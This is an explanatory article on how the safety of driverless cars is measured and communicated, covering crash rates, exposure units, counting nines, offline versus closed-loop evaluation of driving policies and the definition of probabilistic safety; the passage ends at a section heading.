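# Defining and communicating the safety of autonomous vehicles: probability of no failure versus accuracy-style figures

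## What does it mean to say that 99 percent of a driverless car's journeys are safe?

A driverless car steers, brakes and accelerates with no person at the controls. Its sensors feed a computer, which uses a rule called a driving policy to decide how the car moves in each situation. In current cars, the policy is usually a neural network trained on recorded or simulated driving. Driverless taxis are now common in parts of the United States, where Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest service. Sundar Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, told investors that Waymo had passed 500,000 driverless rides a week. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* still gave that figure in November 2026, by which time the service covered 15 US cities.

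The statement "99 percent of this car's journeys are safe" has no definite meaning on its own. A reader would also have to know what counts as an unsafe journey, how much driving the figure covers, and on which roads and in what weather the car did that driving. The figure sounds like a very good mark because exam results and the accuracy of programs that sort photographs are also given as percentages.

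### Failure, exposure and operating conditions

The percentage of journeys called safe can depend heavily on what counts as a failure, which might be a crash, an injury or a drift out of the lane. Ben Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reviews Waymo's filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator, for July to September 2026. In those three months Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California and reported 201 collisions, a count that includes any contact, however minor. Its remote staff had to help a car 161,824 times, or about 4 times per 100 rides. Roughly 99.995 percent of rides went well if a failure means a collision, but only about 96 percent did if it means a car needing a person's help.

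If only crashes count as failures, some dangerous journeys will be recorded as safe. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, gives the department's reasons. Three of the cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November, and in an incident with highway patrol vehicles the next day, video showed a Waymo car trying to get around officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. The report mentions no collision in either case, but the department saw an immediate threat to public safety because the cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones with workers and machinery.

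Exposure is the amount of driving, in miles, hours or journeys, over which someone counts failures. Without it, the count is close to useless. Ten crashes would be a terrible record over a thousand miles but an excellent one over a hundred million. A crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated kind divided by exposure, usually given per million miles. Waymo warns on its public safety page that a growing fleet will have more collisions in total even while its collision rate falls. The arithmetic is right, though the company has an obvious interest in making the point.

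Exposure data are also hard to get. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that US federal rules require operators of driverless cars to report their crashes but not their miles or hours of driving. Nobody can therefore calculate a crash rate from the federal reports alone. The researchers add that, to their knowledge, Waymo is the only company to have released mileage detailed enough to go with its crash reports.

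Operating conditions are the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which a system is meant to drive. Some conditions are far more dangerous than others for any driver, human or automated. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study by Chen and others of one driverless service in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in parts of the city where the ordinary crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet followed its customers into denser districts, and the ordinary crash rate for the places where it drove rose to more than 30 percent above the average. The cars' safety record would have worsened after the move even if they drove just as well as before. Conversely, a company that takes its cars off a difficult kind of road may improve its percentage without improving the car.

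The opening statement would be clumsier but possible to check if it were reworded as "Last year, 99 percent of this car's journeys on surface streets in Phoenix in dry weather ended without a crash that caused an injury."

### From one journey to many

Suppose that the gaps are filled and the figure really is 99 percent. The next difficulty is that nobody makes just one journey.

Call *p* the probability that a single journey ends in failure. At 99 percent, *p* is 0.01, and the chance that the journey goes well is 1 − *p*, or 0.99. If the outcome of one journey has no bearing on the next, the chance that two in a row go well is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance that *n* in a row go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In every other case there is at least one failure, so the chance of that is

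1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 99 percent of journeys are safe and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6 percent over 10 journeys, about 50 percent over 69, 63 percent over 100, and above 99 percent over 500. A person who rides to work and back every day makes 100 journeys in fifty days.

If each journey has a 1 percent chance of failure, the average number of failures in 100 journeys is 100 × 0.01 = 1. That average does not mean a failure is certain. Of many people who each took 100 such journeys, about 37 percent would have no failure, another 37 percent would have exactly one, and 26 percent would have two or more.

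The chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent whenever *p* is small and the number of journeys equals 1/*p*. Under those conditions the formula gives a value close to 1 − 1/*e*, where *e* is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. A car that fails once in a million journeys therefore has about a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in a million journeys. One rider would need many lifetimes to take a million journeys, but a fleet that gives 500,000 rides a week completes that many in two weeks.

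At 99 percent, that same fleet would have about 5,000 failures a week, or one every two minutes. If the failures were crashes, no city would tolerate them for long. Real fleets crash far less often. In the California quarter, a 99 percent rate would have meant about 40,800 failures in 4.08 million rides, and Waymo reported 201 collisions of any kind.

The formula assumes that journeys are independent, which is doubtful for driverless cars. Every car in a fleet may run the same driving policy, so a situation that makes one car fail can make the next one fail too, as seems to have happened with the three cars in the construction zone. A regular route has a similar effect. If the 1 percent of failures all happened at one badly marked junction, commuters who never pass it would have no failures in a year, while those who pass it daily might have hundreds. The fleet would still average 5,000 failures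 a week, because clustering doesn't change the average, but the 63 percent chance of at least one failure for a rider over 100 journeys would no longer hold.

### The same percentage applied to people

A figure of 99 percent also needs a comparison, and the obvious one is with human drivers. Researchers call the human crash rate used for this a human benchmark. The simplest benchmark comes from national totals. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, estimates that police recorded 6.18 million crashes that year, while Americans drove 3.294 trillion miles. That is about 1.9 crashes per million miles.

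Converting this figure to a percentage of journeys requires assuming a journey length. If each journey is 10 miles, there is about one police-reported crash per 53,000 journeys, so about 99.998 percent of journeys are free of one. A car that was "99 percent safe" in the same sense would have such crashes roughly 500 times as often as the human drivers it replaced. The multiple is larger for more severe failures, as the agency's totals for different kinds of crash show.

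| Failure (US, 2024) | Crashes per million miles | One crash per how many 10-mile journeys | How many times worse 99 percent would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 1.9 | 53,000 | about 500 |
| Crash with a non-fatal injury | 0.51 | 196,000 | about 2,000 |
| Fatal crash | 0.011 | 9.1 million | about 90,000 |

These ratios need a correction, because crashes and vehicles in crashes are different counts. When two cars collide, there is one crash but two journeys have gone wrong. According to federal estimates reported by the National Safety Council, a US safety charity, the 6.18 million crashes in 2024 involved 10.9 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The vehicle count is the better guide for someone in a car, who cares whether that car crashes. On that basis, a 99 percent safety rate is about 300 times worse than human driving.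 The human benchmark that Waymo publishes beside its own record also counts crashed vehicles.

Many minor crashes never reach the police. The National Safety Council estimates that there are 13.1 million crashes, including unreported ones, involving 23.3 million vehicles, or about 7 vehicles per million miles. That brings the multiple down to around 140. For crashes in general, then, a car that is safe on 99 percent of its journeys would do somewhere between 140 and 500 times worse than a human driver, depending on which crashes one counts and how.

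Even at 99.997 percent safety per journey, a human driver is likely to be in a crash at some point in their life. The council's totals work out at about 13,700 miles a year for each licensed driver, though they include lorries and other commercial traffic. At 3.3 vehicles per million miles, a driver with that mileage would be in a police-reported crash about once in 22 years, and would have a 90 percent chance of at least one over fifty years of driving. If only 99 percent of their journeys were safe, the same driver would have a failure about every four weeks.

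These are all national averages across every kind of road and driver, so they show the scale of the gap but are too crude to judge a particular fleet. The 201 California collisions, or 6.0 per million miles, are not comparable with the human figures of 1.9 or 3.3, because the California count includes contacts that no driver would report to the police. For crashes that injure someone, Waymo reports a rate well below the human benchmark it uses.

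### Per mile, per hour or per journey

The California record also shows how a percentage changes when only the unit of exposure changes. Throughout the table below, a failure is a collision of any kind, and hours are calculated from an assumed average speed of 20 miles an hour.

| Unit | Units driven, July to September 2026 | One collision every | Share of units without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
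| Mile | 33.3 million | 166,000 miles | 99.9994% |
| Hour | 1.7 million | 8,300 hours | 99.988% |
| Passenger ride | 4.08 million | 20,300 rides | 99.995% |

A smaller unit always gives a higher percentage, because there is less time in it for anything to go wrong. This effect has no natural limit, and using yards instead of miles could add several more digits. If the unit were a day of driving by the whole fleet, each unit would contain an average of more than two collisions. If the collisions happened at random, only about one day in nine would pass without any, and the fleet would be rated "11 percent safe".

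Rates per mile or per ride avoid some of this trouble, since a reader can convert one into another, but the choice still affects comparisons. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's collisions in California fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, a drop of 31 percent. The drop was about 29 percent per ride and about 41 percent per mile. These rates differ because rides fell slightly over the summer while miles rose by 18 percent, and most of the extra miles were driven without a passenger. By the third quarter, 47.9 percent of all miles were empty. How much the fleet's safety improved therefore depends on whether empty miles count as exposure.

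Miles driven without a passenger matter to a pedestrian, because an empty car can hit someone just as an occupied one can. A passenger cares only about the miles with a passenger aboard. The average ride was 4.25 miles long, but the fleet drove more than 8 miles for every ride it gave. Dividing all collisions by the number of rides gives one collision per 20,300 rides, but this includes collisions involving empty cars. If collisions were spread evenly over the miles, a passenger would be in a collision about once in 39,000 rides.

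Insurers have long had to choose a measure of exposure too, and Scanlon and colleagues borrow three tests for a good one from actuarial practice. It should rise in direct proportion to the expected loss, it should be objective and inexpensive to obtain and check, and, less importantly, it should match what people have used before. Miles do well on the last two tests. Odometers record them, and all of the nearly 20 studies that Scanlon and colleagues found comparing driverless cars with a benchmark used them. Miles do only fairly well on proportionality, since a mile through a crowded junction carries more risk than a mile of empty road. Journeys do worse, because a ride around the corner and a ride across a city each count as one. At the human rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, a 4-mile trip is free of a crash 99.999 percent of the time and a 300-mile trip 99.94 percent, even if the driving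 is the same. For the same reason, the multiple of 500 in the comparison with people depends on the assumed journey length of 10 miles. At 4.25 miles, the average length of a Waymo ride, it would be about 1,250.

It is easy to confuse units in conversation. In a 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel said that human drivers make one mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years. The average American driver would take about 29 years to drive 400,000 miles, and the two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year. The word "mistake" also doesn't specify the kind of failure.

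### Counting nines

Engineers who build things that must very rarely fail describe percentages close to 100 by counting the nines. Ninety percent is one nine, 99 percent is two, and 99.9 percent is three. Each further nine means a tenth as many failures. The number of nines is −log₁₀ *p*, where *p* is the probability of failure, and it need not be a whole number. The human record of 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles comes to about four and a half nines for a 10-mile journey.

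Patel's guest in that interview was Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. Asked why driverless cars had taken so long, Karpathy described a "march of nines" and said that "every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time is only the first nine. Karpathy had taken a ride in an early Waymo car around Palo Alto in about 2014, found it perfect and thought the technology was close, but it took many more years. That is less surprising given that a car that fails on one journey in ten will still give nine out of ten visitors a flawless ride.

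If Karpathy is right that each extra nine takes the same amount of work, the percentage is a poor gauge of how much work remains. A team whose car has reached 99 percent has done two units of work, one for each nine, and needs another two and a half to match human drivers on 10-mile journeys. It is less than halfway there, even though only 1 percent of its journeys fail. Each nine also prevents fewer failures than the one before. Over a million journeys, going from one nine to two prevents 90,000 failures, going from two to three prevents 9,000, and going from three to four prevents 900.

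Karpathy's rule is an experienced engineer's impression, and he offered no measurements for it. He was not sure whether his own five years at Tesla had covered two nines or three. A later nine might take more work than an earlier one, because the remaining failures are rarer and leave fewer examples to learn from, or it might take less, because a better training method may remove many kinds of failure at once. The rule is most useful for correcting the idea that little work remains once 99 percent of journeys are safe.

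Nines are also as ambiguous as the percentages they abbreviate. Karpathy did not say what he counted as a failure, or whether he was counting per drive or per mile. Waymo's California collisions come to 4.3 nines per ride and 5.2 nines per mile. Switching from rides to miles therefore adds nearly a whole nine without any change to the car, whereas under Karpathy's rule a gain of that size should take a good deal of engineering.

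### Where a percentage is good enough

Percentages are still a valid way to state the risk. "99.998 percent of 10-mile journeys" and "1.9 per million miles" give the same information, and someone about to get into a car may well find the percentage closer to what they want to know, which is how safe this ride will be. Percentages are also familiar to almost everyone, but how well people understand them when the risk is very small has to be tested by experiment.

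Percentages work well where failures are common and do little harm. For example, Waymo's cars make about 4 requests for remote help per 100 rides. A change to 2 would be obvious in a percentage, and a few thousand rides would be enough to detect it. Each failure usually causes only a short delay and takes some of a remote worker's time. Similarly, in early development, if a car running a new driving policy leaves its lane in one simulated run out of ten, engineers can sensibly track the share of clean runs as it rises from 90 to 95 percent, since nobody gets hurt in a simulator and the change shows in the first two digits.

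When safety is given as the percentage of rides without a crash, differences appear in the fourth or fifth digit, where few readers look. A fleet that gives 500,000 rides a week would have 50 crashes a week if 99.99 percent of its rides were crash-free, and 5 if 99.999 percent were.

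## Why is safety harder to measure than accuracy?

Accuracy is the share of labelled examples that a program gets right. For example, to measure the accuracy of a program that names the animal in a photograph, a researcher collects 10,000 pictures the program has never seen, has people label them, and counts how often the program agrees with the label. The result predicts well how the program will do in use if the pictures are independent of one another and come from the same mix that users will send in.

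Researchers can examine a driving policy in much the same way. In an offline test, they feed it recorded driving and compare its outputs with what the human driver did at each moment, without letting it control a car. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, so its actions affect its later inputs. Offline tests are cheap, quick and harmless, and they produce a figure that looks like accuracy. But driving doesn't meet the conditions under which accuracy is a good forecast.

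### Where the comparison with accuracy fails

A car's steering affects what its cameras show next, whereas a program's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. If the car steers slightly too far left, its cameras will soon show the road from slightly too far left. A driving policy trained only on recordings of good drivers, who seldom drift, has had few examples of that view and is more likely to make another mistake. The camera images then no longer resemble the recordings used to test the policy.

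Accuracy figures also give every mistake the same weight. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives the example of a car changing lanes on a freeway. Plans to merge left and right can be equally far from the recorded path, yet one may be safe while the other hits a car in the next lane. Penalising larger deviations more heavily doesn't solve this, because the size of a deviation is a poor guide to the harm it does. Weighing a dented bumper against a death is a further problem.

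Recorded driving is mostly uneventful. In nuScenes, a widely used dataset, 73.9 percent of the data is driving straight ahead (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*). Suppose one decision in 100,000 is critical, or one every 2.8 hours at ten decisions a second. A policy that got every critical decision wrong and all the others right would be 99.999 percent accurate.

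Real scores show a milder form of the same effect. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) reports scores for three networks that used real dashboard video to choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. Overall, the weakest was right 78.0 percent of the time and the best 83.3 percent. All three scored about 90 percent on straight stretches, but in turns the weakest scored 32.4 percent and the best 50.7 percent. The overall averages hid both how badly the networks handled turns and how much they differed there.

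Finally, safety has no ready-made label. People can agree that a photograph shows a cat, but whether a steering command is safe depends on what happens next. Offline tests usually treat the human driver's action as the correct answer, so they count any other action as an error, even if it would also be safe, and count the human's mistakes as correct. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) argues that judging a network's uncertainty one image at a time cannot show how safely the car will drive. It instead defines safety as the probability that the car stays safe throughout a stretch of driving.

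### How errors compound

Training a policy to copy recorded human driving is a form of imitation learning. Its simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded moment as a separate labelled example. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much worse the real consequences of errors can be than this training method suggests.

Let *e* be the probability of an error at each step, measured in situations the expert driver gets into, and let the drive last *T* steps. If an error affected only its own step, the expected number of steps that go wrong would be *e* × *T*. Ross and Bagnell showed that this number can instead grow as *e* × *T*².

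*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. The probability that the first error comes at step *t* is

*e*(1 − *e*)^(*t* − 1)

because the policy must get the first *t* − 1 steps right and then fail. If it cannot find its way back, it pays for that step and every later one, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 steps in all. Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of *t* gives roughly *eT*²/2, as long as *eT* is small. The cost can never exceed *T*, since a policy cannot go wrong on more steps than there are.

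At ten decisions a second, one minute of driving has *T* = 600 steps. If the chance of an error at each step is *e* = 0.001 and one error doesn't lead to others, an average of 0.6 steps go wrong. If the policy instead gets every step wrong after its first error, the average is 149 steps, or about 15 seconds of driving. Extending the drive to two minutes doubles the first figure to 1.2 but raises the second to about 500.

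This is a worst case, but *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that Ross and Bagnell also proved that the squared term cannot be improved for behaviour cloning. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. Errors compound less on ordinary roads, because a car that has drifted a little can usually steer back.

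Training has also changed. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds of interaction, gradually passing control from the expert to the learned policy. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), developers now commonly start with imitation and then use reinforcement learning, in which the policy practises rare and dangerous situations and is rewarded for good outcomes. The *T*² result is therefore a poor forecast of how a car built in 2026 will drive, but it does explain why a policy with a low error rate on recordings can still drive terribly.

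### Why most wrong decisions do no harm

Small error rates add up quickly even when errors are independent. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and each is correct 99.9 percent of the time. The chance of a minute with no error is 0.999^600, or 55 percent. In an hour, the policy would make 36,000 decisions and an average of 36 errors. For a 99 percent chance of an error-free hour, each decision would have to be correct about 99.99997 percent of the time.

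Such a car is safe for more than 55 percent of minutes, because most wrong decisions have no effect. The car makes another decision a tenth of a second later, which can correct the mistake.

How far a car drifts depends on the pattern of its steering errors as well as their size. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 80 centimetres to spare on each side. At 30 miles an hour, a heading that is one degree off carries it sideways by about 2 centimetres every tenth of a second. If the car holds that heading, it crosses the line after roughly 3.4 seconds. If its heading instead flips at random between one degree left and one degree right every tenth of a second, it will typically be about 14 centimetres off centre after the same time, and a passenger might not notice. A test that averages the size of the errors would give both cars the same score, because each heading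 is off by exactly one degree at every step.

Codevilla and colleagues likewise note that random steering errors produce slight oscillations around the right path, while a lasting bias in one direction ends in a crash. Turning an error rate into a crash rate would require knowing which errors persist, where they happen and whether anything is in the car's path.

### What offline scores predict

Codevilla and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the gap between offline scores and driving success. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, varying the training data, network size and training method. An automated expert handled the throttle and brakes. They tested each network offline, then ran it on 25 trips through a town and weather that were not in its training data. They then dropped the half with the worse offline scores and checked how well the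 score predicted success among the rest.

The usual offline score, the average squared steering error, had a correlation of 0.39 with the share of trips completed. Ignoring the sign, correlation runs from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Squaring 0.39 gives 0.15, so the offline score accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in driving success. Two of the networks had similar offline scores, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The main visible difference in their recorded outputs was one large, brief steering error in a turn.

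The networks were small by present standards, and the tests covered only steering. Aich and colleagues repeated the tests with 82 models, longer routes and a fuller measure of driving. The two offline scores that had done well in 2018, with correlations of about 0.65, had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 in the new tests.

Li and colleagues showed that a planner can also score well without seeing the road. They built one with no cameras, whose only inputs were the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle and a driving command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, its planned path was on average 0.35 metres from the one the human drove. UniAD, a well-known planner that uses cameras, was 0.46 metres off when it also had data on the car's motion and 1.03 metres off without that data. The two planners had the same collision rate in the offline test, 0.37 percent. When the researchers gave another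 camera-based planner blank images, its plans barely changed. A planner can do well on this test without camera images because continuing as before is usually close to what the human did next. However, the camera-free planner's planned paths crossed the edge of the road more often than UniAD's, at 2.9 percent against 1.6 percent.

### Offline and closed-loop results in 2026

Partly in response to such findings, many researchers moved to NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a plan's safety as well as its similarity to a human's plan. The policy is given a recorded scene and plans once. A simulation then moves the car along that plan for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score combines measures of collision avoidance, staying on the road, progress, comfort and the margin before any collision. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026)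 classes the first version of NAVSIM as an offline test except in its scoring, because the policy gets no feedback and other road users don't react to it.

By this measure, the best policies now drive better than people. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, scores its system at 95.3 out of 100 and the human drivers in the recordings at 94.8. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark, the same system scored a record 46.6 out of 100. The two scales differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but few people would read 46.6 as better than human.

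*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran several planners through 433 closed-loop scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. A planner failed a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or strayed 4 metres or more from its route.

| Planner | Offline score (NAVSIM, out of 100) | Closed-loop scenes failed, of 433 | Trained in this simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
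| DrivoR | 93.7 | 217 | No |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 245 | No |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 299 | No |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 63 | Yes |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 35 | Yes |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 247 | No |

DrivoR came within about a point of the human drivers offline but failed half of the scenes. Lao Siji, which Gao and colleagues built, scored five points lower offline but failed 8 percent. Some of this gap has little to do with driving skill. Reconstructed streets look different from camera footage, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the change hurt the planners new to the simulator. They also used these 433 scenes to choose between versions of Lao Siji.

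One of their smaller comparisons avoids part of that problem because it is between variants of a single system. One variant, trained longer on recorded driving, had the lowest offline distance error in its family. In the simulator, it added more crashes and departures from the road than any other variant that relied more heavily on human recordings.

Closed-loop tests also have faults. Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, is one of the most widely used. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's software often discards the planner's steering and aims the car at the next point on the route. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, the driving score of one planner, UniAD, fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while the score of another, VAD, hardly changed. They also tested a dummy planner that ignores its sensors and follows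 the route at a constant 5 metres a second. Under the default settings, it scored 48.57, within five points of both UniAD and VAD.

The driving score is an odd measure of safety. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route therefore scores 50 out of 100, the same as a car that stops halfway and harms nobody.

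Many closed-loop tests also reuse the kinds of situations the policies were trained on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned policies on familiar routes and on altered versions of the same routes. The share of routes completed without an offence fell by an average of 22.8 percent on the altered versions. In one scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road on it. The four strongest policies, including one with a laser scanner to measure distance, had near-perfect scores on the familiar version and scored zero with the wall in place.

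### Counting takeovers and near misses

Road tests are more realistic than simulations, but serious crashes are so rare that a test fleet may drive for years without having enough of them to show how safe it is. Companies and regulators have therefore counted more frequent events. The best known is the disengagement, in which a human safety driver takes over or the system hands over control. California requires companies that test there to report disengagements.

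Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don't Add Up* (2018) compared the disengagement reports of two leading companies, Waymo and General Motors' Cruise division. Waymo reported 0.178 disengagements per thousand miles, or one every 5,600 miles, and Cruise reported 0.79, or one every 1,270. But witnesses had seen at least four Cruise disengagements that were missing from its report. In two of them, a Cruise car got stuck, once behind a taco truck and once behind a bus. Nobody was in danger in either case, and it isn't obvious whether a safety measure should include such cases.

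The number of takeovers also depends on the safety drivers. *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports* explains that they are usually told to step in if they have any doubt. What counts as doubt varies between drivers and companies. A company could halve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer, which would make the tests more dangerous. Cars without a safety driver have no such takeovers to count, and requests for remote help measure something else.

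Google, whose project later became Waymo, tried to separate serious takeovers from the rest by replaying them in simulation to estimate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. *Google releases detailed intervention rates*, a blog post on the company's first report to California, put these "simulated contacts" at one every 74,000 miles, or 13.5 per million miles. That is about twice the human rate of 7 crashed vehicles per million miles, which includes unreported crashes. The comparison is rough because the contacts were simulated.

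Chris Urmson, who then led the project, suggested that this rate might not keep falling, because the company was taking its cars to new and more difficult places. The same caution applies to disengagements generally, which depend on operating conditions, as crash rates do. In Google's report, the distance between takeovers that the software requested after detecting a fault rose from 785 to 5,300 miles, but takeovers for safety reasons became more frequent, with 29 of the 69 occurring in the last five months.

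Near misses measure safety more directly than disengagements do, since each one could have ended in a crash. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if both kept their course and speed. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a change in their rate can be detected sooner. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes near misses and crashes rise and fall together. Google's replays also required guessing how other drivers would have reacted.

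### What accuracy is still good for

Offline tests can be made better at predicting driving success. When Codevilla and colleagues added views from two side-facing cameras to their offline test, the correlation between offline scores and driving success rose from 0.39 to 0.77. Those views resemble what a car sees after it has drifted, so the test now included situations in which the policy had to recover.

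Aich and colleagues gave more weight to errors that a model made when it was unsure, on the theory that driving goes wrong at those moments. They measured uncertainty by how much each network's outputs varied when they ran it several times with parts of it randomly switched off. Weighting errors this way raised the correlation with driving score to 0.69, and to 0.80 when they used a group of separate models instead. The advantage was less clear outside the simulator. When they drove a small remote-controlled car around a pedestrian plaza, a plain average of the errors tracked its driving score better than the weighted average.

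*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for methods that had taken both offline and closed-loop tests. The most encouraging figure is for NAVSIM's score, which had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score across eight methods. The distance between planned and recorded paths did not reliably predict the driving score, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven methods.

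The correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's offline score and the driving score is weak evidence that the offline test can predict crashes. It is based on only eight methods, and the driving score rewards reaching the destination as well as avoiding crashes. The part of NAVSIM's score that measures progress had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, compared with 0.45 for collisions and 0.59 for time to collision. One reason the collision correlation was low is that all eight methods avoided collisions in at least 97.8 percent of the offline scenes, so their collision scores differed little.

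Offline scores may be more trustworthy when engineers compare versions of the same design. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which closed-loop failures fell predictably as offline error fell within one family of models, but this relationship did not hold across families. Gao and colleagues' variant with longer training suggests that the relationship can also fail within a family, at least for small changes.

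Accuracy works best as a measure for testing components. Questions such as whether a picture contains a pedestrian or whether a traffic light is red have definite answers that do not depend on what the car does next. A car that often misses pedestrians is unfit to drive, and an offline test will show this without putting anyone at risk. Aich and colleagues cite earlier work in which a standard object-detection score correlated with driving quality better than other offline measures did.

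A car with good components can still be unsafe. In one *Fail2Drive* test, a policy correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle. Another policy received the exact position of every object directly from the simulator, so it could not make perception errors, yet its score on fully blocked roads fell by 69.5 percent. Component tests also become harder to apply as developers replace separate modules with a single network. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla did this in 2024 with a software version that uses one network to turn camera images into control commands.

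## How can safety be defined as a probability of no failure?

Michelmore and colleagues at the University of Oxford define probabilistic safety as the probability that a car driven by a neural network stays within a chosen set of safe states throughout a stated period.

### The definition

Time runs in steps, numbered from 0. At each step there is a state, which includes the position, speed and acceleration of the car and of every other vehicle, pedestrian and obstacle on the map. The driving policy never receives this full description. It gets a noisy sensor image and turns it into a command, and the scene moves on to its next state. Because traffic and weather are uncertain, two runs from the same start can go differently. Probabilistic safety is then

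η = P(ω(k) ∈ X for every k from 0 to T, given π)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example: a turn at a roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| ω | A path, meaning the sequence of states and commands in one run | One simulated drive through the roundabout |
| ω(k) | The state at step *k* | Where everything is, *k* steps after the start |
| X | The safe set | All states in which the car is between two boundary lines |
| T | The time horizon, or last step that counts | The step at which the car has taken its exit |
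| π | The driving policy | The network that turns an image into a steering angle |
| P | The probability over all paths that the policy might produce | The share of runs that go well, in a stated mix of weather |

A policy is "δ-safe" if η is at least δ, where δ is a chosen threshold. A policy with η = 0.91 is 0.9-safe but not 0.95-safe.

A run is safe only if the car stays in the safe set at every step, so leaving it for a single step makes the run a failure, however well the car drove before and after. A run in which the car wobbles all the way round but never crosses a boundary still counts as safe. This definition avoids one of the main problems with accuracy, because nobody has to decide what the correct steering angle was at each moment.

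Someone has to choose the safe set X and the time horizon T, and both choices affect η. Enlarging X never lowers η, and extending T never raises it. The definition also doesn't require the car to get anywhere, so a car that never leaves its parking space could have a probabilistic safety close to 1. Many researchers therefore study a stricter property called reach-avoid, which requires the car to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state on the way.

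### Its origin in control engineering

The definition comes from control engineering, where a reachability problem is to determine whether a system will enter some set of states within a given time. If nothing about the system is random, the answer is yes or no. In 2008, Abate, Prandini and colleagues worked out the random case for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. Their example was a heating system that must keep several rooms within a temperature range while heating only one at a time. They called a system safe "with at least probability 1 − ε", or δ-safe with δ = 1 − ε, if its probability of staying in the safe set for the whole period is at least 1 − ε.

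Safety can often be stated only as a probability. *LUCID* (2025), a paper on certifying systems from recorded data, points out that there is generally no yes-or-no answer when random disturbances have no upper limit. For example, a strong enough gust of wind would push any car out of its lane. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) describes probabilistic safety as widely used and gives an equivalent wording for no failure, that the system's first exit from the safe set comes after the horizon.

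Abate and colleagues also showed how to calculate the probability by working backwards from the final step. For example, an invented car can be centred in its lane, drifting, or out of the lane. At each step, a centred car stays centred with probability 0.95 and starts to drift with probability 0.05. A drifting car returns to the centre with probability 0.9 and leaves the lane with probability 0.1. With no steps left, any car still in its lane is safe with probability 1. With one step left, a centred car is safe with probability 1 and a drifting car with probability 0.9. With two steps left, a centred car is safe with probability 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995. Probabilities for longer periods are calculated in the same way, one step at a time.

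| Steps left | Safety if centred now | Safety if drifting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.990 | 0.896 |

A policy's safety therefore depends on the starting state and the horizon. If the car could choose among several commands in each state, the same backward calculation would also find the safest one.

This works for the invented car because it has three states and known probabilities, but a street has neither. Abate and colleagues also assume that the controller has access to the true state of the system, while a car must infer it from its sensors. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) warns that falsely assuming perfect knowledge can make the calculated probability too high.

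### Estimating the probability from simulated runs

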